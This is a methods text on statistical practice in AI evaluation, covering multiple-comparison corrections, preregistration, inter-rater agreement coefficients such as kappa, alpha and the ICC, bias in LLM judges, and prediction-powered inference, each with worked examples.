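The 60% figure assumed independent tests, which a rater study almost never has. If system A gets high scores by chance, it will look good against B, C and D. With four equally good systems and one criterion, the chance of at least one false positive among the six pairs is about 20%, compared with 26% for six independent tests. With three criteria, the chance is between 20%, if raters give each answer the same score on all three, and 49%, if the criteria are unrelated.

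Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under this dependence but are stricter than necessary. In Arawjo's simulations of 1-to-5 ratings, Bonferroni produced at least one false positive in 2.9% of studies, below the 5% allowed. The Romano–Wolf procedure was less strict, with a rate of 4.3%. It resamples whole items, keeping all the systems' scores on an item together, to estimate how large the biggest chance difference tends to be.

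The gain in power was small, however. Bonferroni separated the best system from every other in 38% of the simulations, Holm in 39% and Romano–Wolf in 41%. Benjamini–Hochberg, which has a looser guarantee, did so in 44%. A researcher would gain far more from a better sample than from a more sophisticated correction. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf only for 30 or more items. For fewer, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm that uses the fact that some null hypotheses cannot be true together.

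Dependence between tests is a bigger problem for Benjamini–Hochberg, whose guarantee covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. Pairwise comparisons may not meet these conditions, because if B scores high by chance, A's lead over B shrinks and B's lead over C grows. A version that holds under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests. With this version, only the 0.004 in the list of five would remain significant.

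None of these procedures can correct a p-value that was calculated wrongly. In the worked example of the variance formula, the standard error was 0.064, but treating the 300 scores as independent gave 0.022. A researcher who made that mistake and then applied Bonferroni for 18 tests would still get a false positive about 30% of the time on each test. The false positives would also tend to agree with one another. If three raters like long answers, they may prefer the wordier system on helpfulness, accuracy and tone, and a reader could mistake that one shared preference for three separate pieces of evidence.

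### The cost in power

Correcting for 18 tests raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.99. A study with 80% power for a single test would then have about 42% power for each test, and would need nearly twice as many independent observations to get back to 80%. These figures assume that the standard error is well estimated. When three raters are the unit of analysis, the threshold rises from 4.3 standard errors to about 19, which no plausible difference between two systems would reach.

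The main argument against correction in small studies is that they already miss most real differences, and a stricter threshold makes them miss more and exaggerate the few they detect. Missing a difference can also be worse than a false alarm, for instance if a new version of a model gives more harmful advice than the old one. The choice of which tests to correct together is also partly arbitrary, since it seems odd that evidence about helpfulness should weaken because the raters also scored tone.

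Whether researchers should correct for multiple tests depends on what they intend to claim. If they will claim an improvement when any of three criteria shows one, they have three chances of a false positive and should correct for them. If they will claim it only when all three do, they can test each at 0.05, because extra criteria then make a false claim less likely.

The simplest remedy for the loss of power is to name one primary outcome in advance, test it at the full 0.05, and treat everything else as secondary. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this in the last of its three blind evaluations, which compare programs that propose new materials and include 1,885 pairs in all. The researchers registered one program as the primary comparison of the third evaluation before they had any results from it. The drawback is that a surprising result on a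 secondary outcome needs another study to confirm it.

A hierarchical model instead treats the differences between systems as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards their average, most strongly where the estimates are noisy. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, every estimate moves halfway to the average. This counteracts the exaggeration directly, without a separate threshold for each test. But the model has to estimate the spread of the true differences, and four systems provide little information about it. It also has to include a separate term for the raters' leanings, or the estimated differences between systems will partly reflect the panel's tastes.

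Researchers can also report the uncorrected results and call them exploratory. This is honest if the label also appears in the abstract and somebody later tests the promising results on new ratings.

### Choices made after seeing the ratings

Every correction needs a count of the tests, but a paper's count may leave out analyses that the researchers tried and dropped. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) defines p-hacking as tuning analytic choices until a test reaches significance. In a study with three raters and three criteria, researchers could keep all the raters or exclude any one of them, and combine the scores by mean, median or majority vote, which gives 36 possible analyses of a single comparison.

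Excluding a rater can change the result most when the panel is small. In the plain study, the three raters gave B leads of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 points, an average of 0.2. Excluding the third rater raises the average to 0.35, and excluding the first reduces it to zero. A researcher could defend either exclusion, since the first rater's score is far from the other two and the third rater disagrees with the majority about which system is better. Sadab and Sakhawat's ranking of models was just as sensitive to leaving out one rater.

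Even an honest researcher who runs only one analysis can have a multiple-testing problem. They may have chosen that analysis because of how the data looked, and different data would have led them to a different, equally reasonable one. The p-value therefore understates how easily chance could have produced some significant result. Gelman and Loken call this the "garden of forking paths", a phrase that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) takes up.

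Readers can seldom check how a study filtered its ratings or resolved disagreements between raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that 6% of its 284 papers described any filtering, and about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. Of the papers that explained this, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. Some of the papers that didn't report these steps had nothing to filter or resolve, but a reader cannot tell which.

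LLM judges add another set of choices. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes p-hacking, which changes the analysis, from changes to the model's configuration, which alter the data themselves. It points out that these risks accumulate. A researcher who dislikes a judge's scores can reword the prompt and get new ones the same day. The money and time needed to repeat a human evaluation limit how often anyone will do it.

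### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting the data, usually on a website that adds a time stamp. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, list the items on a standard form: the main hypothesis, the outcome and how the researchers will measure it, the conditions, the exact analysis, the rule for excluding observations, and the sample size or what will determine it. For an analysis of system errors, they would add the number of judges, their training and how the researchers will assess their reliability. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason.

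Preregistration was very rare when they wrote. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own. No comparable count exists for 2026, although examples are easier to find. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, say they know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that published its hypotheses and families of tests before running the models.

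Alseelawi and Aljumaily's benchmark will test whether models treat people from different Iraqi regions and communities alike, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. They have fixed in advance four confirmatory hypotheses, the exclusion rules and the families of tests for Holm's correction. Comparing the quality of answers across 100 pairs should give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations, but with the 40 pairs from any one domain, the difference would have to be 0.52. They will therefore treat results for single domains as descriptive. They have published the protocol without results, so we don't yet know how closely they will follow it.

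*IatroBench* (2026), which measures whether models leave out medical information that a patient needs, prints each publicly registered test beside the one its researchers ran. For one hypothesis, the plan was to average scores by scenario and exclude empty answers. The researchers instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score for harmful omission. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models meet the criterion and GPT-5.2 misses it (p = 0.08). There may be good reasons to count an empty answer as an omission, but without the registered plan readers would not know that GPT-5.2's result depended on doing so.

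Even a sound preregistration can leave problems in place. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), 22 trained people rated everyday scenarios with a hidden constraint, and the researchers froze the analysis code together with the plan. But they used the same ratings to select the scenarios and to set the human standard of comparison, which makes the standard too favourable, as they acknowledge. Van Miltenburg and colleagues add that plans have gaps, that a dishonest researcher can register several, and that people think of many good hypotheses only after looking at data. For the last problem, they suggest exploring freely and then preregistering a follow-up, which could be just the human evaluation. Preregistration also does not add raters, so a study with three raters is still small.

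### Research ideas from people and from a language model

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how these decisions affect a real result. The study compared three sets of 49 research ideas. For the first set, 49 NLP researchers wrote one idea each. For the second, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them, and the set was selected using that ranking. For the third, one of the authors chose ideas by hand from the same AI-generated pool. Then 79 experts, who did not know where each idea came from, wrote 298 reviews, scoring novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Each idea had two to four reviewers.

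The researchers ran the comparison three times, once each with the review, the idea and the reviewer as the unit of analysis. The table shows how much higher the agent's own top-ranked ideas scored than the human ones.

| Unit | Sample | Novelty | Reported p | Excitement | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 109 AI, 119 human | +0.80 | below 0.01 | +0.64 | 0.04 |
| Idea | 49 AI, 49 human | +0.76 | 0.03 | +0.62 | 0.08 |
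| Reviewer | 70 who scored both | +0.94 | below 0.01 | +0.73 | 0.01 |

The estimates barely change between the first two rows, but the difference in excitement is no longer significant in the second, because several reviews of one idea are not independent evidence about ideas in general. The difference in novelty remains significant throughout. None of the differences in feasibility or expected effectiveness is significant.

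Si and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, and the result in the middle row depends on how many tests it covers. Recalculating from their means and standard deviations gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0056 for novelty, so the reported 0.03 is that figure multiplied by five, for the five criteria. But they compared two sets of AI ideas with the human ones, which makes ten tests, and multiplying by ten gives 0.056. Holm's procedure over the same ten tests gives 0.045, because two results for the hand-picked ideas have smaller p-values and so this one is multiplied by only eight. The hand-picked ideas' 0.92-point lead in novelty remains clearly significant under either correction.

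The p-values by reviewer seem to be uncorrected, although the table's caption mentions a correction. A difference of only 0.08 points has p = 0.74, which a fivefold correction would have raised to 1. The difference in novelty would stay significant after a correction for ten tests here too, but the difference in excitement might not.

The finding on novelty is fairly solid, even if the p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on 79 reviewers, compared with a median of three raters in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, and it holds whether ideas or reviewers are treated as the sample. The researchers' mixed-effects models supported the same conclusion. The evidence on excitement is weaker and depends on choices that a reader could reasonably make either way.

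### The same ideas after three months' work

An idea can sound novel but produce no useful results, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited researchers to carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each one a human or AI idea within their preferred topics. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours' work. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the resulting short papers, again without knowing whether the ideas came from humans or AI. The team preregistered the design and hypotheses and controlled the false discovery rate.

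This time the human ideas scored higher. With reviews as the unit, their lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, where the averages were 4.00 and 3.41. No difference was significant when ideas were the unit, and the adjusted p-value for overall quality was 0.175. The significance came from counting four or five reviews of one project as independent. The tests on reviews were one-sided and those on ideas two-sided, but two-sided tests on the reviews would still give adjusted p-values of about 0.03.

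Si and colleagues say they lack the power to confirm their registered hypothesis that the two kinds of idea differ after execution. Their p-values imply a standard error of about a third of a point, so the study had 80% power only to detect a difference of roughly 0.9 points or more. The observed difference in overall quality was 0.56 points.

They put more weight on how far each idea's score fell between the two rounds. AI ideas lost 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. Human ideas lost 0.63 overall and hardly changed on the other three measures. With each idea counted as one observation, AI ideas fell significantly more than human ideas on all four measures. The team checked whether changes to the projects could explain this difference. In six AI projects, the people carrying out the idea had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic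 one, and at least one reviewer gave such a project a lower score for it. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusion.

The size of the gap needs more caution. The gap is the sum of the AI ideas' lead in the first round and the human ideas' lead in the second, and most of it comes from the first. On effectiveness, the AI ideas that people carried out led by 1.17 points in the first round, but the lead in the full 2024 study was only 0.38 points, or 0.47 for the hand-picked ideas. The AI proposals among the 43 ideas had therefore scored unusually well against the human ones, probably in part because of lucky reviews, and that luck would not carry over to new reviewers. With the full study's lead, the gap on effectiveness would be about 1.1 points, or roughly two standard errors, instead of 1.8 points.

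The follow-up does not contradict the original finding that experts judged the AI ideas more novel as proposals, but it removes the reason to think those ideas would make better research. After execution, the AI ideas scored 0.17 points lower on novelty (adjusted p = 0.59), and neither group was demonstrably better on any measure.

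## Agreement between raters, and between raters and LLM judges

Researchers who rely on a small panel often defend it by reporting how closely its raters agreed, as about half of the multi-rater papers in Mei and colleagues' survey did. They reason that if three people independently give the same scores, a fourth probably would too. Agreement is some evidence of that, but how much depends on the coefficient, the choice of items and how the researchers want to use the ratings.

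### The main coefficients

Suppose two raters label 100 model outputs as safe or unsafe. Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of outputs to which both gave the same label. Its weakness is that two people who labelled at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. For each label, the researcher multiplies the proportions of outputs that the two raters gave that label, then adds the products. If both raters call half the outputs safe and half unsafe, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

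Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, which wastes information on a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. In its quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so a 1 against a 5 is penalized sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters. If n people rate each item and n_ij of them choose label j for item i, the share of rater pairs that agree on item i is

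P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With three raters, P_i is 1 for a unanimous item and 1/3 for a two-to-one split, because only one of the three pairs agrees. P_o is the average of P_i over all items, and P_e is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

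D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses the measure of disagreement, for example 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones, or the squared difference for scores.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as numbers and gives the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions. For a single rating by a rater drawn from a larger population, it is

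ICC(2,1) = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]

These are variances of individual scores, so the rater term measures how much raters differ in harshness. In the earlier variance formula, it measured how much they differ in favouring one system over another. ICC(3,1) leaves the rater term out, so a rater who takes a point off every item lowers only the version that includes it. That version is the right one if raters divide the items among themselves, because a harsh rater then lowers the scores of only some items.

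The table follows the guide to agreement measures by James (2026), *Counting on Consensus*, with small additions.

| Coefficient | Kind of rating | Raters | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | The same two throughout | Not allowed |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two throughout | Not allowed |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered labels | Three or more, who may differ between items | Every item needs the same number |
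| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more | Allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | Allowed if a mixed-effects model estimates the variances |

### The same 92%, two very different kappas

Now suppose the two raters agree on 92 of the 100 outputs. Kappa still depends on how common each label is.

| | Labels equally common | 94% labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 46 | 90 |
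| Both say unsafe | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first rater says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the right-hand column, each rater calls 94% of the outputs safe, so they would agree on 88.7% of outputs by chance (0.94² + 0.06²). Their actual agreement is 3.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.3.

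The same can happen with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which two vets judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed, based on the condition of the dogs' eyes. For the left eyes, the vets agreed in 53 cases (88%), nearly all of them "yes", but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and left the seven disagreements as they were, kappa rose to 0.77.

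Many statisticians call this a paradox and blame the coefficient. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recounts Gwet's objection that kappa computes chance agreement from all the ratings, even though raters had good reasons for most of them. Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the right-hand column. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 stayed near the observed agreement, while kappa began to fall noticeably once one label made up more than 60% of cases.

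For a safety study, however, the low kappa is informative. Between them, the raters flagged ten outputs as unsafe, but they agreed on only two of those. If they had agreed on 92 safe outputs and no unsafe ones, kappa would be −0.04, and AC1 would still be 0.91. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a similar case in which kappa is negative and AC1 stays close to raw agreement. AC1 is therefore a poor guide to whether raters can recognise a harmful output, because it can remain at 0.91 when they never agree on one.

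Researchers can supplement both numbers by reporting agreement separately for each label, as Kowalska and colleagues recommend. This is twice the number of outputs to which both raters gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the example, it is 96% for "safe" and 33% for "unsafe". Researchers can also add more borderline or harmful outputs to the agreement sample to better estimate agreement on the rare label, but the resulting kappa then describes the enriched sample and not the outputs a user would see.

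Numerical scores have the same problem, because the ICC rises when items differ more, even if the raters are no more careful. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the overall Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 was calculated by pooling every quality that people rated. It is higher than the average for the separate qualities because it also reflects agreement about how the qualities differ from each other. If everyone rates fluency high and depth low, raters can appear to agree even if they cannot tell a deep answer from a shallow one.

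### One rating and the average of several

Low agreement between individuals does not make their average useless. If the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k such ratings:

R_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The reliability of average ratings is the correlation to expect between one panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size. With r = 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81. Reliability rises with more raters because their separate errors partly cancel, while the part of the scores that reflects the item stays the same in every rating.

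A paper can report the reliability of the same set of ratings as 0.3 or 0.81, depending on whether it means a single rating or the average. ICC(2,1) is the label for a single rating and ICC(2,k) for the average, but papers sometimes print only "ICC". James cites work by Wong and Paritosh that recommends reporting the reliability of the average when researchers will use only the average. This is sensible if the paper also gives the single-rating figure, since readers need it to plan a study with a different number of raters.

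The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. If ten raters all prefer long answers, their average score will be very reliable but just as biased as one rater's score.

The ICC also describes agreement on the scores of individual items, while most studies want to know which system is better. Suppose items differ with a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, the residual standard deviation is 0.4, and raters' preferences for B over A vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those preferences lower the single-rating ICC only from 0.86 to 0.85. But with three raters, they alone make the 95% interval for the difference between the systems extend about half a point either side. The comparison can therefore be inconclusive even when raters agree closely on which answers are good. Agreement on the difference, as shown by each rater's average preference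 or the ICC of the difference scores, is more relevant.

### Intervals and verbal thresholds

A kappa calculated from a sample of items has sampling error. If two raters agree on 24 of 30 outputs and use both labels equally, kappa is 0.60, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.89. When labels are rare, even 100 outputs are too few for a precise estimate, and the kappa of 0.29 in the earlier table has an interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. The vets' kappa of 0.18 had an interval from −0.02 to 0.38.

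These intervals account for variation between samples of items but not between raters. The kappa from a single pair of raters is weak evidence of how well another pair would agree. A p-value does not help either, because it usually comes from a test of whether agreement is better than chance, and even very poor raters can pass that test.

Most papers nevertheless describe kappa with a verbal label. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch (1977), values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. The interval from 30 items runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on that scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule that 0.6 is acceptable and 0.8 is strong. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. The scales also differ, so the vets' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on one and "poor"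 on two others.

The reliability a study needs depends on its purpose. A single-rating reliability of 0.3 may be enough if ten people rate each item, and 0.8 may be too low if one person's label decides whether a company releases a model. Fixed words for ranges of values are convenient and stop researchers from calling any value they get good, but they ignore these differences. James cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with a replication benchmark, in which a second group of raters labels the same items. This takes more work, but it measures whether other raters would give the same labels, which is what readers usually take agreement to mean.

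### Noise to reduce, or judgement to keep

Researchers disagree about what low agreement means. The traditional view is that each item has a correct label and disagreement is error. The remedy is a clearer definition, more training, or discussion until the raters settle on one answer. Howcroft and Rieser's work supports this view, since raters agreed more closely after training.

Others argue that disagreement often reflects real differences between people. James cites studies that found large differences between countries in what people label as hate speech in English. A majority vote records the larger group's answer as the truth and discards the smaller group's. High agreement can also have bad causes, such as crude guidelines, raters with the same background, or deadlines that push everyone towards the obvious answer. On this view, researchers should keep the whole distribution of labels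 and report who gave each label.

Whether disagreement between raters indicates an error depends on the question. If two raters disagree about whether a summary gives the wrong date, at least one of them is wrong. But there may be no single answer to whether a joke is offensive, and a panel trained until it agrees may simply have learned the researchers' opinion. Such training makes the ratings more consistent but not more representative of users.

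The distinction also affects the sample a study needs, because adding items averages out careless mistakes but not stable differences of opinion about the systems. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking people to rate some items twice. The disagreement is mostly noise if raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, but if they repeat their own answers, it mostly reflects differences in opinion or in how they read the instructions. The drug-discovery study included this check but repeated only five questions.

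### Two people at 0.17, two models at 0.60

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested whether research questions written from older astronomy papers anticipated later work. Raters read each question with abstracts of later papers, then decided whether those papers had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. Mao, a self-described non-expert, and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 questions without knowing which system had written them. They agreed on fewer than half the questions, and Cohen's kappa was 0.17.

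Five language models labelled the same questions. Their kappa with the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, and their kappa with Mao was at most 0.10. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, and most pairs agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the human raters.

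The gap between 0.17 and 0.60 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but it does not show that the models were right. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.02 to 0.32 and 0.46 to 0.74. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, partly because both almost never chose "answered". The two newest models used all the labels, but models trained on similar text may tend toward the same interpretations. A researcher who validated the judge against another model would have reported agreement of about 0.6 and missed how poorly the judge matched people.

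Mao blames the labels, because the instructions never specified how much progress counts as an answer. That is plausible, but one pair of raters isn't enough to establish it, especially when one is a non-expert. Two astronomers might have agreed much better. The human raters also did not label the questions twice, so we can't tell whether they disagreed through carelessness or a consistent difference in standards.

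The low kappa mattered less for comparisons between systems. Mao drew 40 random questions from each of four systems and had three models judge them. No judge reversed any of the four main rankings, although two produced some ties because they rarely used certain labels. Absolute rates, such as the share of questions answered, depended heavily on the judge. Three models that share a preference could still agree on the wrong ranking, so this check is weaker than a new panel of people.

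### What a consistent LLM judge proves

An LLM judge can agree with itself, with other models or with people, and high agreement of one kind is weak evidence of the others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times to 97% and 92% of the answers, respectively. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were too high by an average of 23 and 9.5 points.

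The nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs and an ICC(2,k) of 0.996 for their average rating. Unreliable human ratings therefore cannot explain the judges' errors, but people rarely agree this closely on open-ended text, so the task may be unusual. Both judges are far behind current models, so the size of their errors should not be assumed to apply to newer ones.

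Self-consistency also depends on what changes between runs. Mao's main judge, GPT-4.1, nearly reproduced its labels when asked again with the same prompt (kappa 0.95 and 0.91 in two checks). Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57.

The better test compares the judge with people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this by adding the model's labels to the human pool and checking whether Krippendorff's alpha changes. More often, researchers have people score a few dozen outputs, report a kappa or a correlation, and then use the judge to score thousands more. If the agreement looks good, they run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them.

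### How a small bias survives high agreement

In September 2026, Arawjo tested this practice with simulated judges that favoured one group of outputs. Tests on the raw judge scores produced far too many false positives. For many agreement measures on 1-to-5 ratings, including quadratic-weighted kappa and the ICC, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher Cohen's kappa lowered the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

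Suppose, for example, that people find systems A and B equally good, and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and it also adds 0.1 points to its score for every answer from B. That bias lowers the ICC between judge and people from 0.926 to 0.924, a change too small for any validation study to detect. When A and B are compared, the judge's random errors average out as the sample grows, but the 0.1-point bias remains. If the differences between the judge's scores for paired answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the false-positive rates are as follows.

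| Number of prompts | Standard error | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | Almost 100% |

If the LLM judge added 0.1 points to both systems' scores, the bias would cancel when the scores are compared, as a human rater's harshness does. A bias towards one system would remain in the comparison, just as one rater's preference would on a one-person panel.

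This also explains why the risk of a false positive can rise with agreement. If a judge's random errors shrink while its bias stays the same, agreement improves and the standard error falls, so the bias becomes easier to mistake for a real difference. The risk falls again near perfect agreement, which is possible only if the bias is also close to zero. A noisier judge is no safer to use, because it also misses real differences. The level of agreement at which the risk peaks depends on the biases that Arawjo simulated. Judges without a bias towards one group kept the false-positive rate at 5% throughout.

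Real judges have small biases of this kind. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had three models from different companies score translations from 1 to 5. The models agreed with one another more than three professional linguists did (alpha 0.82 against 0.69), and their average score correlated with the linguists' average at 0.78. The sample used for that correlation had equal numbers of good and bad translations, which probably raised the figure, because most translations in normal use score near the top.

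The judges still gave translations by their own company's models an extra 0.025 points, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Averaging over three companies' judges reduced the advantage to about 0.01 points. This bias is far too small to matter when models differ by several tenths of a point, as many in that benchmark do, but it could decide a comparison between two nearly equal models if the sample were large enough.

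Arawjo gives a case where the bias did matter, using 860 student essays on four topics. Six models scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, quadratic-weighted kappa between the models' average and the average of two trained raters was 0.66, which is "substantial" on the usual scale. Across all 860 essays, the model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. Trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

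A judge's bias can hide a real difference as easily as it can create a false one. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, the judge favoured long answers, and a new prompt made the answers shorter and better. The new prompt raised the true score by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored the old and new prompts' answers almost equally, even though its ICC with the human scores was 0.83.

### Prediction-powered inference

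Subtracting the judge's average error is a natural remedy, and prediction-powered inference does this while also allowing for uncertainty in the size of the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average score it works as follows:

1. Choose n outputs completely at random and have people score them.
2. Have the judge score those n outputs and N others.
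3. Average the judge's scores on the N outputs that people did not score.
4. On the n outputs with both scores, subtract the judge's score from the human score and average the differences.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

If y is a human score and f a judge score, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

where the first sum covers the N outputs and the second covers the n. A judge that is half a point too generous raises the first term by half a point and lowers the second by the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, and the researcher doesn't need to know what causes its errors.

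Suppose the judge gives 1,000 outputs an average of 3.8. On 50 others, people give an average of 3.3 and the judge gives 3.7. The correction is −0.4, so the estimate is 3.4. Its variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(θ̂) = σ²(f)/N + σ²(y − f)/n

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.81/1,000 + 0.25/50), or 0.076. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 50 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.141. Adding the judge's scores therefore gives the same precision as about 170 human scores. Subtracting 0.4 from all the judge's scores and treating them as human scores would give a standard error of about 0.03, because that calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the correction.

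To compare systems A and B, the researcher applies the same formula to score differences. People score both systems' answers to the same n prompts, y becomes B's human score minus A's on each prompt, and f becomes the same difference in the judge's scores. The judge's usefulness then depends on how well it predicts the human differences. This can be much harder than predicting individual scores, because two good answers to an easy prompt may both get a 5 from everyone.

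The basic formula can do worse than human scores alone if the judge is poor, because σ²(y − f) may exceed the variance of y. A later version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it for text evaluation, the estimate becomes

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − λf)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's scores, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. In the example, the best λ is about 0.92.

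### When there are few human scores

With large samples, PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human scores alone, whatever the judge. The guarantee does not hold for small samples, because the researcher has to estimate λ from only a few human scores. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores and a very large number of judge scores, PPI++ is more precise than human scores alone only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human scores. The threshold is 0.28 with 15 human scores, 0.24 with 20 and 0.19 with 30.

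With 20 human scores, a useless judge adds only about 5% to the variance. Intervals that are too narrow are a more serious problem. On protein-structure data, where predictions and true values correlated at 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, largely fixed this but raised the correlation needed for the predictions to help. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that the method sometimes did worse than labels alone when there were very few labels.

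With too few judge scores, the method can also require more human labels than an analysis that uses human labels alone. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues with only 1,000 unlabelled cases, the basic version needed 869 human labels to detect an effect, while the analysis without predictions needed 652.

Arawjo offers a rule for planning. If a study has n human scores per system out of N outputs in total, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores that applies to the planned test, the human scores are worth about

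n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

scores without a judge. With 30 human scores, 300 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, that is 47, a gain of 17. Even with unlimited judge scores it would be 50, because the gain can never exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Arawjo suggests aiming for ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below 0.2. The recommended minimum is 30 human scores per system, and the package's floor of 15 applies to them too.

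In Arawjo's simulations, nine corrected tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5% when people scored a random sample. On the essays, the corrected test no longer found a difference (p = 0.31), and when the human-scored essays were chosen at random 300 times, it was significant in 5% of them. Testing only the 30 human scores per topic would also have avoided the false finding, but the correction added power, equivalent in that example to having 47 human scores per topic instead of 30.

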